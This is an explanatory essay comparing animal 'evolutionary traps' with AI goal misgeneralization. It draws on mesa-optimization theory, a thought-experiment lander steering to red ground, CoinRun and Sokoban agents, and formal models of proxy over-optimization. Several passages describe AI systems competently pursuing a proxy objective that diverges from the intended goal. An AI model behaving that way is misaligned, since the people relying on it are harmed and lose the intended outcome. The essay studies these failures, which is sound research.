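# How animals that plan little diverge from reproductive fitness

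## Fitness, proxies and planning

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, yet many animals act in ways that leave them with fewer. A moth circles a lamp instead of feeding or mating. A reed warbler brings insects to a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's eggs out of the nest. A songbird nests in the thick cover where a wood meets a field, and predators take the brood.

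These animals show little sign of deliberation. The moth responds to light, the warbler to a gaping mouth and the songbird to a pattern of vegetation, and such responses served their ancestors well. Biologists have studied for decades how far animals like these can stray from reproductive success, and with what consequences. Researchers on artificial intelligence took up the question more recently because training a neural network resembles natural selection in one respect. Each process keeps whatever scores well on some measure, but the system it produces need not pursue that measure. Some of these researchers read the animal cases as evidence that a system can, without planning, depart from the objective that shaped it. Others accept that this happens but argue that the departures stay small without planning.

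### What selection builds

Fitness is an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations, through its own offspring and through those of relatives, who share many of its genes. Because fitness is an expectation, a well-built bird that lightning kills in its first year still had high fitness. A cue is a feature of the world that an animal detects and responds to, such as brightness, a chick's gaping mouth or a vegetation edge. A proxy is something an animal or system responds to or pursues that was correlated with the selected objective in past conditions. A gaping mouth is both a cue and a proxy for a warbler, because one in its nest usually belonged to its own young. Sweetness is a proxy that animals seek out, and it was correlated with calories, which were correlated with fitness.

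Divergence is behaviour that lowers an animal's fitness relative to an available alternative because a proxy no longer correlates with fitness. A bird whose whole valley floods loses fitness without diverging, since it had no better site to choose. Some water insects diverge by laying their eggs on roads, which can reflect polarized light more strongly than streams do. The insects go to the stronger signal, and the eggs die. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* (2019) describes this as perhaps the most compelling case of its kind. Biologists use the term "evolutionary trap" for cases where rapid environmental change leads animals to prefer an option that lowers their fitness, and "ecological trap" when that option is a place to live or breed.

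The standard explanation of why animals pursue proxies rather than descendants comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1992), *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. Over many generations, selection acts on inherited design features according to how they affected the reproduction of their bearers and their bearers' kin. The resulting mechanisms, together with an animal's current surroundings, produce its behaviour. Selection does not adjust what the animal does in a particular situation. Tooby and Cosmides therefore conclude that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". They allow that some mechanisms seek goals, but they expect these to be immediate goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, and think it probably impossible for any computational system to hold fitness itself as a goal.

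That last claim is stronger than the argument needs. It is enough that an animal cannot observe fitness when it chooses. A bird has to build its nest and lay its eggs well before the food for its chicks appears, so it needs a cue, such as day length or temperature, that predicts when the food will come. *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2011) models this problem. The best date for an activity varies from year to year with variance $\sigma_T^2$. The animal does not know this year's date, but it detects a cue whose correlation with the date is $\rho$. If the loss from mistiming grows with the square of the error, at a rate $K$, then the best rule is to act on the average best date for the cue value it detects, and the average loss under that rule is $K\sigma_T^2(1-\rho^2)$. With a correlation of 0.75, an animal following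 the rule still has about 44% of the loss it would have with no cue. Even a perfectly adapted animal therefore makes errors every year, because its information is incomplete. These errors become divergence only when the relation between cue and date changes and the old rule is no longer the best one.

In the 1980s many behavioural ecologists explained animal behaviour by its effect on current fitness rather than emphasising past selection. Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested that social systems vary within a species because a single underlying rule, something like rearing as many offspring as possible, produces different behaviour in different settings. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, replied that an organism's genes are fixed at conception, before it meets the conditions of its life. Any behaviour that suits the present does so, they argued, because the present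 still resembles the past in the ways the organism's mechanisms depend on. They thought the rival view confused the "goal" of evolution with the goal of the animal, an easy mistake because selection and some psychological mechanisms both work by feedback. They added that a planner has to sort new situations into categories, and that past selection shaped those categories.

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, brought the idea to a wider audience. Its main example is human taste. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. Taste buds have stayed the same, but cheap calories have become a hazard. Ice cream, with more sugar, fat and salt than any ancestral food, is what ethologists call a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than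 the natural one. But in Yudkowsky's account, taste lowers fitness by creating a desire for chocolate, which then leads to a plan to get some. Because the example involves a good deal of planning, it doesn't show what taste would do alone.

### From reflex to planning

Planning means comparing possible courses of action by their predicted results before acting. An animal that executes adaptations can also plan if its adaptations allow it, just as a chess program executes instructions and also searches for good moves. Animal behaviour ranges from no planning to a fair amount.

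In a reflex, the simplest case, a stimulus directly drives a movement, as when light from above guides a flying insect's posture. In a fixed response, a cue releases a whole act, or a chain of acts in which finishing one step creates the condition that releases the next. According to *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (2016), such chains can fail when surroundings change, because the steps no longer link up correctly or no longer achieve what they evolved to achieve. A habit is also a response to a stimulus, but the animal acquires it by practice. In planning, the outcome an animal expects from an action helps determine whether it acts.

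The usual example of a fixed chain of behaviour, the digger wasp *Sphex*, is weaker than its many retellings suggest. In the version that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, a wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch it. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects again, forty times over. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to its sources. Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who first ran the test, did count forty repeats by one wasp, but in another colony of the same species he found wasps that soon stopped inspecting and pulled the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three rounds. Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps in a 1985 study, moving the prey to as many as fifteen places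 for each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition almost certainly adaptive, since prey can jam in the nest if a wasp pulls it in backwards. The story is therefore a poor example of rigid behaviour, and a worse one of divergence from fitness, because the wasps that kept repeating may have lost little by it.

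Experimenters can distinguish habit from planning with the outcome-devaluation test, which Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the rat gets the pellets together with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick, and it learns to refuse them. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing brings food it dislikes. Control rats get the same pellets and injection on separate days. If the first group presses less than the controls, those rats must be using their knowledge of what pressing produces and of its current value to them. If they keep pressing for food they would refuse, they are acting from habit.

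The amount of practice does not by itself determine whether an animal's behavior is habitual or goal-directed. When the lever is available throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit. Bouton's group trained rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, and after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses the rats still pressed less when the pellets were devalued. In a later experiment, the predictability of the reward made the difference. Rats that could earn a pellet in every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn one in only half the tones did not, perhaps because an uncertain reward keeps attention on the action. Even after a habit forms, a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed control.

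The devaluation test is better at finding planning than at ruling it out. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that sensitivity to devaluation confirms goal-directed control, while no comparable criterion identifies a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that in people, a devaluation step that works poorly can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Even a clear pass shows only simple planning about whether to press, not a search several steps ahead. The test also needs an outcome that an experimenter can devalue separately from the act. That is easy with a food pellet but hard with a clutch of eggs, so claims that a nesting bird plans little rest mostly on other evidence.

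### Evolution as a precedent for machine learning

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known use of evolution in the AI debate. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally among possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer. If it produces a network that itself searches, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective.

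Hubinger and colleagues offer biology as an illustration. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, without trying to achieve anything. Humans have heuristics too, but their brains also run goal-directed searches, which let them do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. People place little explicit value on the frequency of their genes, so when they pursue their own goals in new ways, their fitness can be very low. The standard example is contraception. Natural selection made sex rewarding as a proxy for fitness, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. Hubinger and colleagues use a broader example, the decision not to have children, and present it only as a possible one.

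"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution only as a loose analogy for machine learning. A footnote calls it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and says it is not expected to survive intense scrutiny. At most, it could prove that one optimizing process can produce another with a different objective. The paper gives a sentence or two to animals that merely carry out heuristics, and it does not estimate how badly they do when conditions change. Another footnote is more relevant to these animals than the analogy is. It explains that the worry is optimization towards some coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that.

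### Two routes to divergence

Distribution shift is a change from the conditions in which a behaviour was selected or trained. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which a program is trained to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish between the two aims. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the program may reliably go to the red objects. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in new conditions, an aim other than the one selected or trained for.

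The timing model of McNamara and colleagues gives the cost of a shift for an animal that goes on following its old rule. Suppose the best date moves by $\alpha_T$ standard deviations and the cue moves by $\alpha_C$, with everything else as before. The extra loss is then

$$K\sigma_T^2(\alpha_T - \rho\,\alpha_C)^2.$$

Suppose a migrant times its journey by day length, which climate change doesn't affect, while the best arrival date moves earlier. Then $\alpha_C$ is zero and the loss is proportional to $\alpha_T^2$, so a shift of half a standard deviation causes a quarter of the loss caused by a shift of a whole one. If instead the cue moves and the best date stays the same, the loss for a given shift in the cue is proportional to $\rho^2$. An animal whose cue used to correlate 0.9 with the best date loses nine times as much as one whose cue correlated 0.3, because selection had made it follow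 the cue more closely. This calculation doesn't involve planning. The lake sturgeon, which spawns by temperature and the lunar cycle, may be a real example of such a mismatch. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* (2026) links climate-driven changes in its spawning to lower survival of the young.

The other route is over-optimization, which means pushing a proxy so far that the objective it stood for begins to fall, even if the surroundings stay the same. Schools that teach to the test, for example, can raise scores while education gets worse. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, gives two reasons why this happens in human institutions. A proxy has to work with limited time and information, so it never captures the whole goal, and any proxy that decides a competition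 becomes a target for the competitors. He later extended the claim to brains and ecosystems with the neuroscientist Yohan John and others. Their paper, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), argues that wherever incentives or selection work on an imperfect proxy, pressure arises that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. It adds that the failure is often only partial, which matters for any claim about its size.

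Brood parasites, which lay their eggs in other animals' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young, show how distribution shift and strong pressure on a proxy can occur together. When a cuckoo lays in a warbler's nest, the nest's contents change, which is a distribution shift for the warbler. The warbler's proxy, its response to begging, also comes under strong pressure because cuckoo chicks that draw more food from their hosts leave more offspring. That pressure comes from selection on cuckoos rather than from the warbler.

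### Strong in which sense, mild by which measure

"Optimization strength", how hard a process pushes towards an outcome, therefore needs dividing up before anyone can say whether weak optimizers make small errors. Four senses recur in the argument over animals:

- Search before acting is how many options an animal compares, and how far ahead it looks. The reflex has none of it, and a rat that passes the devaluation test has at least a little.
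- Learning within a life can be powerful with no search at all. A thousand rewarded presses may leave a rat with a very reliable habit and no regard for the pellet.
- An animal can also act weakly or strongly on a cue. In the timing model this is the slope of the response, and more generally it is how much the animal will give up to follow the cue. A moth at a lamp may do no searching and still score high here.
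- Selection on whoever exploits the animal takes place in another lineage, over generations. It can build an exaggerated signal, and the animal that responds to it need be no better at optimizing than its ancestors were.

The claim that errors stay "mild" has the same problem, since a loss can be small by one measure and large by another. The most obvious measure is the loss per error. For mistiming, McNamara and colleagues list losses ranging from slightly fewer offspring to death by starvation on a badly timed migration. The total loss also depends on how often the error happens. An animal that loses its whole brood one year in a hundred gives up about 1% of its breeding over the long run, while one that loses a twentieth of its brood every year gives up 5%, although the first error looks far worse.

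The effect on the population is a third measure, and it cannot be inferred from the other two. According to *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* (2018), a population's initial rate of decline depends on how poorly its traits fit the new conditions, as when a lethal chemical kills all but the few individuals that can break it down. But a large loss to individuals may barely change the population's size if the animals that fail would have found no territory anyway.

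The final measure is how long the error lasts, within a life and across generations. A rat can recover from a habit in an afternoon. But some traps give an animal only one chance to respond in its life cycle (*Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change*, 2021), so learning cannot help that animal. Selection on its descendants then has to correct the error, and it often cannot keep pace with changes that people make.

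## The view that divergence needs no planning

An animal can stray from fitness without planning if three things are true of it:

1. Selection has built its behaviour out of responses to cues, because the animal cannot observe fitness when it acts.
2. A cue and fitness can come apart.
3. When they do, the response goes on working as before, so that the animal still reaches the light or fills the gaping mouth.

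Such an animal will sometimes act, reliably and with some skill, in ways that reduce its number of offspring. None of the premises involves planning, so an animal that cannot plan can still diverge. This leaves open whether animals that plan diverge more often, or lose more fitness when they do.

The claim that selection builds responses to cues fits moths well but is too narrow for animals that learn. Selection gave rats a taste for some foods and a way of learning what brings those foods, but they learn to press levers only through practice. A trained rat can therefore go wrong if the lever stops delivering food or if the food stops being good for the rat. Learning adds a second proxy for fitness without removing the one that selection installed. Planning doesn't remove it either, because an animal that compares outcomes needs some way of scoring them, and selection can only give it proxies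 for fitness to score them by. Since planners and non-planners both rely on proxies, the argument can't show what difference planning makes.

John and colleagues point out that the past contains a finite set of environments, while the number of possible future ones is unlimited. Even random change in a complex world should therefore tend to weaken the link between the cues animals follow and fitness. This doesn't show how fast the link will weaken, and some links last longer than others. Biologists call a signal an index when it depends physically on the quality it advertises, so an animal can't easily fake it. Cues also differ in how directly they depend on what they indicate. Warm weather brings out the caterpillars that a bird feeds its young, whereas day length only coincides with them, so a warming climate should mislead a bird that relies on day length sooner than one that relies on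 temperature.

A response often stops working when conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues note that their maze program, faced with blue doors and stray red objects, might not head reliably for either. Animals fail like this too, as when a fixed chain of acts stops partway through. Such a breakdown can harm an animal as much as a trap does, but the animal isn't steadily heading toward anything. The difference matters to AI researchers because a system that loses its skills in new conditions is merely useless, while one that keeps them and pursues something else may do harm. The argument needs only some responses to survive the change intact, and water insects that lay their eggs on roads have such a response. They find the surface, settle and lay as their ancestors did over streams.

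### An agent made of if-statements

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, made the same argument about machines in 2020. He had already complained that the definition of an optimizer in "Risks from Learned Optimization" was too narrow to fit even people. He thought that someone deciding what to do next relies mostly on heuristics, then weighs three or four alternatives at most. He wanted researchers to worry about a broader failure, in which a system keeps its capabilities in new conditions but no longer serves the intended end. Critics asked him for an example that involved no optimizer.

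His answer was the "switch-case" agent, named after the programming statement that picks one of several branches. The agent repeatedly takes in an observation, uses it to decide which of a list of states the world is in, and carries out the sequence of actions stored for that state. It never generates or scores options.

Barnett's example was a simulated spacecraft from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of practice environments for software that learns from rewards. The craft earns its reward by setting down on a landing pad. Barnett changed one thing: during training the pad is always red, and the colour is part of what the agent observes. Two flags are what really mark a pad, but red ground predicts the reward just as well, so training might produce something like this:

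| Where the red ground lies | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

Now suppose that the craft arrives somewhere with a red crater and a blue pad. It steers to the crater as smoothly as it used to steer to the pad. For readers who thought a soft landing in a crater would do little harm, Barnett offered the example of a vehicle that drives into one. This lander is a thought experiment; nobody trained it. It shows that a system can steer competently to the wrong destination without search, but not how often training would produce such a system.

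Barnett described the lander as mistaken about where the pad is but warned against taking this literally, because the program locates red ground correctly. Nothing in the program is false, so better information about the world wouldn't by itself fix it. Similarly, sharper eyesight would do little to help a warbler whose rule is to feed whatever gapes in its nest.

Barnett thought this problem was not limited to very simple systems, because the stored actions can be as elaborate as one likes. An agent could have subroutines for proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris and still choose among them with a switch statement. One commenter objected that computing a route is a search. Barnett agreed, but replied that the failure comes from the outer loop, which picks the wrong subroutine, and that subroutine then does its job well. I think this reply is fair but weakens his claim.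 The simple lander diverges without any search, while the capable agent's abilities still depend on search, even though none of its searches has a wrong objective. The same commenter asked why humans evolved to search at all if bundles of heuristics work as well, which Barnett's lander doesn't help answer.

### Whether a switch statement sets an objective

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper, replied that Barnett had described ordinary optimization in which a switch statement determines the objective. He saw no reason to expect objectives to be uniform across situations. Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is more natural to say that this person is following a rule than that they are maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and a lawyer in the rest.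 Anyone can invent an objective for any behaviour this way. A calculator, Barnett said, could count as maximizing the probability of whatever output its source code leads to, but that description adds nothing to the source code.

Hubinger and colleagues had made much the same concession in their own paper. They distinguish the objective a system uses internally from its "behavioral objective", which an observer would infer from what the system does. They allow that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioral objective, to behave like a bottle cap, but they call such objectives neither interesting nor useful. So the dispute is about when it is useful to credit a system with an objective.

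A sensible test is whether the objective predicts behaviour in untried conditions. "Reach red ground" predicts that the lander will go to the crater. But if a wall stands between the lander and the crater, the prediction fails, because the table has no entry for walls and the craft flies into the wall. A program that searched for routes to red ground would go round. The 2019 definition also classifies a system as an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour, and the lander has no search inside it. Hubinger's reply therefore fits the capable version of the agent much better than the simple one.

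Barnett feared that researchers who expect every dangerous system to contain an explicit objective would build inspection tools that fail on systems without one. Hubinger thought a fixed switch easy to inspect and worried more about a system whose objective changes in a feedback loop with its own optimization, as people's objectives seem to. He also doubted, without much confidence, that anything short of optimization could pose a serious risk, but this doubt concerns the size of divergence, not whether it occurs.

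Much of this can stay unsettled for the animal argument. Many flying insects stay upright by turning their backs to the brightest part of their surroundings. A moth that only does this has no real objective, yet it loses as much fitness at a lamp as a moth that wanted to be there. Hubinger and colleagues did not commit to the opposite view in their 2019 paper either. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, call the assumption reasonable, and add in a footnote about its necessity that it will probably need further examination. One co-author later told Barnett that talk of mesa-optimization was too specific for the practical worry. This co-author was happy to drop the claim that learned agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals generally differ from the criterion that selected it.

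### Ants that follow one another

A commenter on Barnett's agent suggested a living example, the "death spiral" of army ants, which biologists call a circular mill. The commenter wrote that ants may or may not search internally, but that the spiral could arise without it. *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* (Delsuc, 2003) says a mill begins when something disturbs the ants' chemical communication and a group of foragers loses the main column of the raid. The ants then run in a dense circle until they all die of exhaustion, according to a longer passage from Delsuc in the New Statesman. Researchers can reproduce mills in the laboratory. The ants move in disorder for a while, then collectively settle on a random direction, and the circle forms through simple rules of motion and direct interactions between neighbours.

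Army ant mills, in which ants follow one another in a circle, fit the premises closely. Ants of the species *Eciton burchelli* are virtually blind, and up to 200,000 of them may take part in one raid. Following the ants ahead normally leads a forager to prey or back to the nest, and ants in a mill follow just as accurately. Unlike the lander, they keep the false cue going themselves, because each ant is the signal for the one behind it. A brief accident can therefore keep them circling until they collapse.

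An ant colony finds things by trial, sending out foragers and following up the trails that lead to food. It doesn't compare the predicted results of different raids before starting one, so it doesn't plan in the sense used here. This holds even if, as the commenter suggested, foraging is a search spread over many ants that no single ant carries out.

The effect of a mill on a colony's fitness is harder to determine. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) is an early detailed study, and The Daily Ant (2024), a blog, reports that most of Schneirla's ants were dead by the end of the next day. But worker army ants leave essentially no offspring, so their deaths affect fitness through the queen's reproduction. A colony may hold half a million workers, so a mill that killed 500 of them would take about 0.1% of its workforce. Some mills are far bigger. In 1921, William Beebe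 described one that he estimated was about 370 metres around, with each ant taking two and a half hours to complete a lap. Still, the title of Schneirla's paper suggests that mills are uncommon. Mills show clearly that divergence needs no planning, but they are poor evidence that it greatly reduces fitness.

### Pressure on a proxy

Barnett's lander goes wrong because its surroundings change. John and colleagues propose a more general mechanism, which they call proxy failure. In their account, a regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal, meaning a state it seeks to establish, by giving feedback to agents. The agents needn't be conscious or even active. The proxy is the property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate its goal.

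Their opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and then, as the corpses piled up, for tails at one cent each. Rats without tails began to appear in the city, and some residents began breeding rats. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

The theory rests on three propositions:

- **A.** A regulating system with a goal will typically use a proxy, or a set of proxies, to pursue it.
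- **B.** Feedback based on the proxy creates a pressure that drives proxy and goal apart.
- **C.** The proxy diverges from the goal when nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains that pressure.

John and colleagues support proposition A by arguing that a regulator can't observe most goals directly, can't foresee every consequence, and has to rank its options on a single scale. Proposition B has two conditions. The feedback must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. These often take less effort than ways that do serve it, and agents that compete on the proxy tend to end up using them.

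Animals can game a proxy without intending to, because random mutation will eventually produce an easier way to score well on it. Newborn opossums, for example, race to their mother's pouch, and those that arrive too late die. One observer counted 18 reaching a pouch with 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret this race as the mother's way of screening her young for quality, with speed as the proxy. Marsupial infants have exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak infant that puts its growth into forearms can beat a healthier one that develops evenly, even though neither infant nor mother plans anything.

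John and colleagues chose the term "proxy failure" by analogy with "market failure", so it covers partial failures too. Some proxies inflate but stay informative, because the ranking of competitors can survive even if all their signals double. Others depend too directly on the goal to drift far from it. Selection also acts on the regulators that use proxies. A mother whose test picked out the wrong young would leave fewer descendants, which limits how bad the test can get. Biologists disagree about how strong this limit is. Some expect any lasting signal to be honest, because selection would have removed dishonest ones, while others think unreliable signals can persist for a long time.

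This theory is still loose. John and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that complexity makes divergence more likely, and that they don't know what a formal model of the general mechanism would look like. But the theory is useful for sorting the animal cases if we also ask whether the agents receive any feedback. The last two rows of the table extend the scheme to the warbler and the moth.

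| Case | Regulator | Agents | Proxy | Feedback to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | Colonial officials | Rat catchers | Tails | One cent a tail |
| Peafowl | Peahens | Peacocks | Showy plumage | Matings |
| Opossums | Mother | Newborns | Speed to a teat | Milk |
| Cuckoo in the nest | Warbler | Chicks | Begging | Food |
| Moth at a lamp | Moth | Sources of light | Brightness | None |

The warbler fits easily, because its feeding puts begging under just the pressure that proposition B describes.

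Proposition B doesn't apply to a moth circling a street lamp, because the lamp gains nothing from the moth and leaves no descendants. Treating natural selection as the regulator and moths as the agents doesn't help, because selection favors moths for their surviving offspring and not for the brightness they reach, so any pressure on them is towards fitness. (A moth trap would be different if its maker kept whichever lamp caught the most moths.) The remark about unlimited future environments does cover the moth, since it holds that random change alone tends to separate a proxy from its goal. John and colleagues treat that remark as a preliminary to their stronger argument that optimizing a proxy steers a system towards the conditions in which the proxy fails.

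Their account supports the view that divergence needs no planning, but it describes two mechanisms that should produce different patterns of loss. Where there is pressure to exploit the animal, there is in effect a search for the signal that exploits it best, and that search continues if the animal's defences improve. Where there is no such pressure, the loss can be anything from trivial to fatal, depending on how far conditions happen to have changed and how strongly the animal responds. If the animal's response to a lamp improved, for example, the lamp would not change to counter it.

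### Trained agents that may plan after all

Barnett's lander was imaginary, and for a while the best real counterpart was an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on levels where a coin was always at the far right end, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped pits all the way to the end of the level, and often ran past the coin. They also built a game Barnett had proposed, in which an agent needs keys to open chests. An agent trained with few keys and many chests tended to gather more keys than it needed once keys were plentiful.

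These experiments test the claim that competence survives better than most field studies can, because the experimenters changed only one thing and could observe the same agent before and after the change. The training method was "model-free", meaning that it adjusts a network directly towards actions that earn reward, without giving it a model of the game or a procedure for looking ahead, so it was natural to count the CoinRun agent as a system that diverged without planning.

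But "model-free" describes only the training method, not what the network has learned to compute. The clearest evidence that such a network can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind found that a network trained on Sokoban without a planner solved more levels when they gave it extra steps of computation before its first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal state of a similar network to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would later move or push a box there. The classifiers worked, so the network was representing its route in advance. The route also took shape over the steps of computation,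 and when the researchers overwrote it with a different one, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a similar Sokoban network. They found parts that extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and others that drop the less promising branches. The network plans by the definition used here, though it differs from a textbook search program in some respects, such as handling each box separately.

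The Sokoban work shows that an agent's training method isn't enough to conclude that it doesn't plan. The CoinRun agent may still not plan, since running to the right and jumping over obstacles takes far less foresight than Sokoban, and a table of responses not much longer than the lander's might be enough. But anyone who wants to use CoinRun as a case of divergence without planning has to look inside the network first. Researchers who study animal behaviour have the same difficulty with the devaluation test.

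## The view that divergence stays small without planning

Animals that don't plan may still diverge from reproductive fitness, but only slightly. On this view, such an animal has only the responses that selection and practice have given it. When conditions change, many of those responses stop working, and the rest lead to the same mistake each time. A planner can diverge further because it can find new ways to pursue an aim that no longer serves its fitness and get around obstacles.

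Hubinger and colleagues give a reason for this view. A system that searches chooses each action based on its own objective, so they expect it to keep pursuing that objective after a distribution shift, even where the objective no longer matches what training rewarded.

They also offer a simple model of when a planner is worth building. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate behaviours. Suppose that selection can supply $P$ bits in total, and that an animal meets $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour. Fixed responses then get $P/N$ bits per situation. Alternatively, selection can put $f(x)$ bits into a brain that does $x$ bits of searching on the spot, and each situation gets

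$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and a brain capable of 10 bits of search uses 500 of it. With ten kinds of situation, fixed responses get 100 bits each and the planner gets 60. With a hundred kinds, fixed responses get 10 and the planner gets 15. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it suggests that plants behave more simply than humans because search helps more when selection has to cover a great many situations.

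In a new situation the planner still has its 10 bits, and whether they help or harm depends on its objective. Hubinger and colleagues give people choosing not to have children as an example of harm, but they also think internal search lets humans "massively outperform other species" in new environments. A planner whose proxies still work will cope with a changed world better than an animal with fixed responses. So the argument shows only that planners' worst failures can be worse, not that planners lose more fitness on average.

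Hubinger relied on a similar idea when, in his exchange with Barnett, he tentatively doubted that anything short of optimization could pose a serious risk. He accepted that simple examples of competent misdirection without search were easy to produce, but thought that robust capabilities need optimization. He meant risk to people. A lander that sits in the wrong crater fails its mission completely, though its owners lose only one spacecraft. Similarly, an animal that drinks from a poisoned pool loses all its remaining fitness but threatens nobody. Hubinger's claim therefore applies to animals only in a weaker form. An animal that doesn't plan can ruin itself, but only in a few ways, and it can't invent new ones.

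### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize the idea that hard optimization does the damage in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The cost $C$ of a state also rises with each attribute, and because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if $C$ is at most zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy.

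Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. As the machine raised the proxy, total utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell quickly. If each attribute's minimum is zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the best state has 5 of each attribute and a total utility of 20. The state with the highest proxy score has about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, so its total utility is about 14.1.

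Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum. This doesn't by itself mean the person is worse off, because the gains in the attributes the proxy includes might outweigh the losses in the others.

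The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example that shows both outcomes. True value is $x + y$, say happiness plus beauty. The proxy is $x$ alone, neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Suppose that the world starts at (3, 3), and that the optimizer uses up spare resources before it gives up any $y$.

| State $(x, y)$ | Resources used | Proxy | True value |
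|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | about 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | about 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, while true value rises, falls back to its starting level, and then drops well below it. At (3.58, 3) the resources run out, and increasing $x$ further requires reducing $y$. A small cut in $y$ there allows an increase in $x$ only two-thirds as large. At (4, 2) the increase is a quarter as large as the cut, and near the corner it is about a nineteenth.

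A weak optimizer that stops at (3.58, 3) has improved the true value, and only one that keeps going does harm. An optimizer that starts at the best possible state, about (3.32, 3.32) with a true value of 6.64, can only make things worse, but a weak one does so slowly. Trading $y$ down to 3 lowers the true value by only 0.06, while trading it down to 2, about four times as big a cut, lowers it by 0.64, roughly eleven times as much. Long selection should leave an animal near such a balance, so mild pursuit of a proxy should reduce its fitness only slightly.

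### Which conditions produce a loss

If the same optimizer starts at (2, 2), where true value is 4, it passes through (4, 2), where true value is 6, and ends at the same corner, where true value is 4.25. Stopping at (4, 2) would have been much better, but the optimizer still ends slightly ahead of where it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for failure holds in the example from either starting point. It requires the set of feasible states with at least a given utility to be compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or below that utility. They prove that the condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy drives utility below any given level, provided that the minimum value of a missing attribute is low enough. Neth points out that the minimum may not be that low. In the example, the optimizer that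 starts at (2, 2) ends up better off only because $y$ can't fall below zero.

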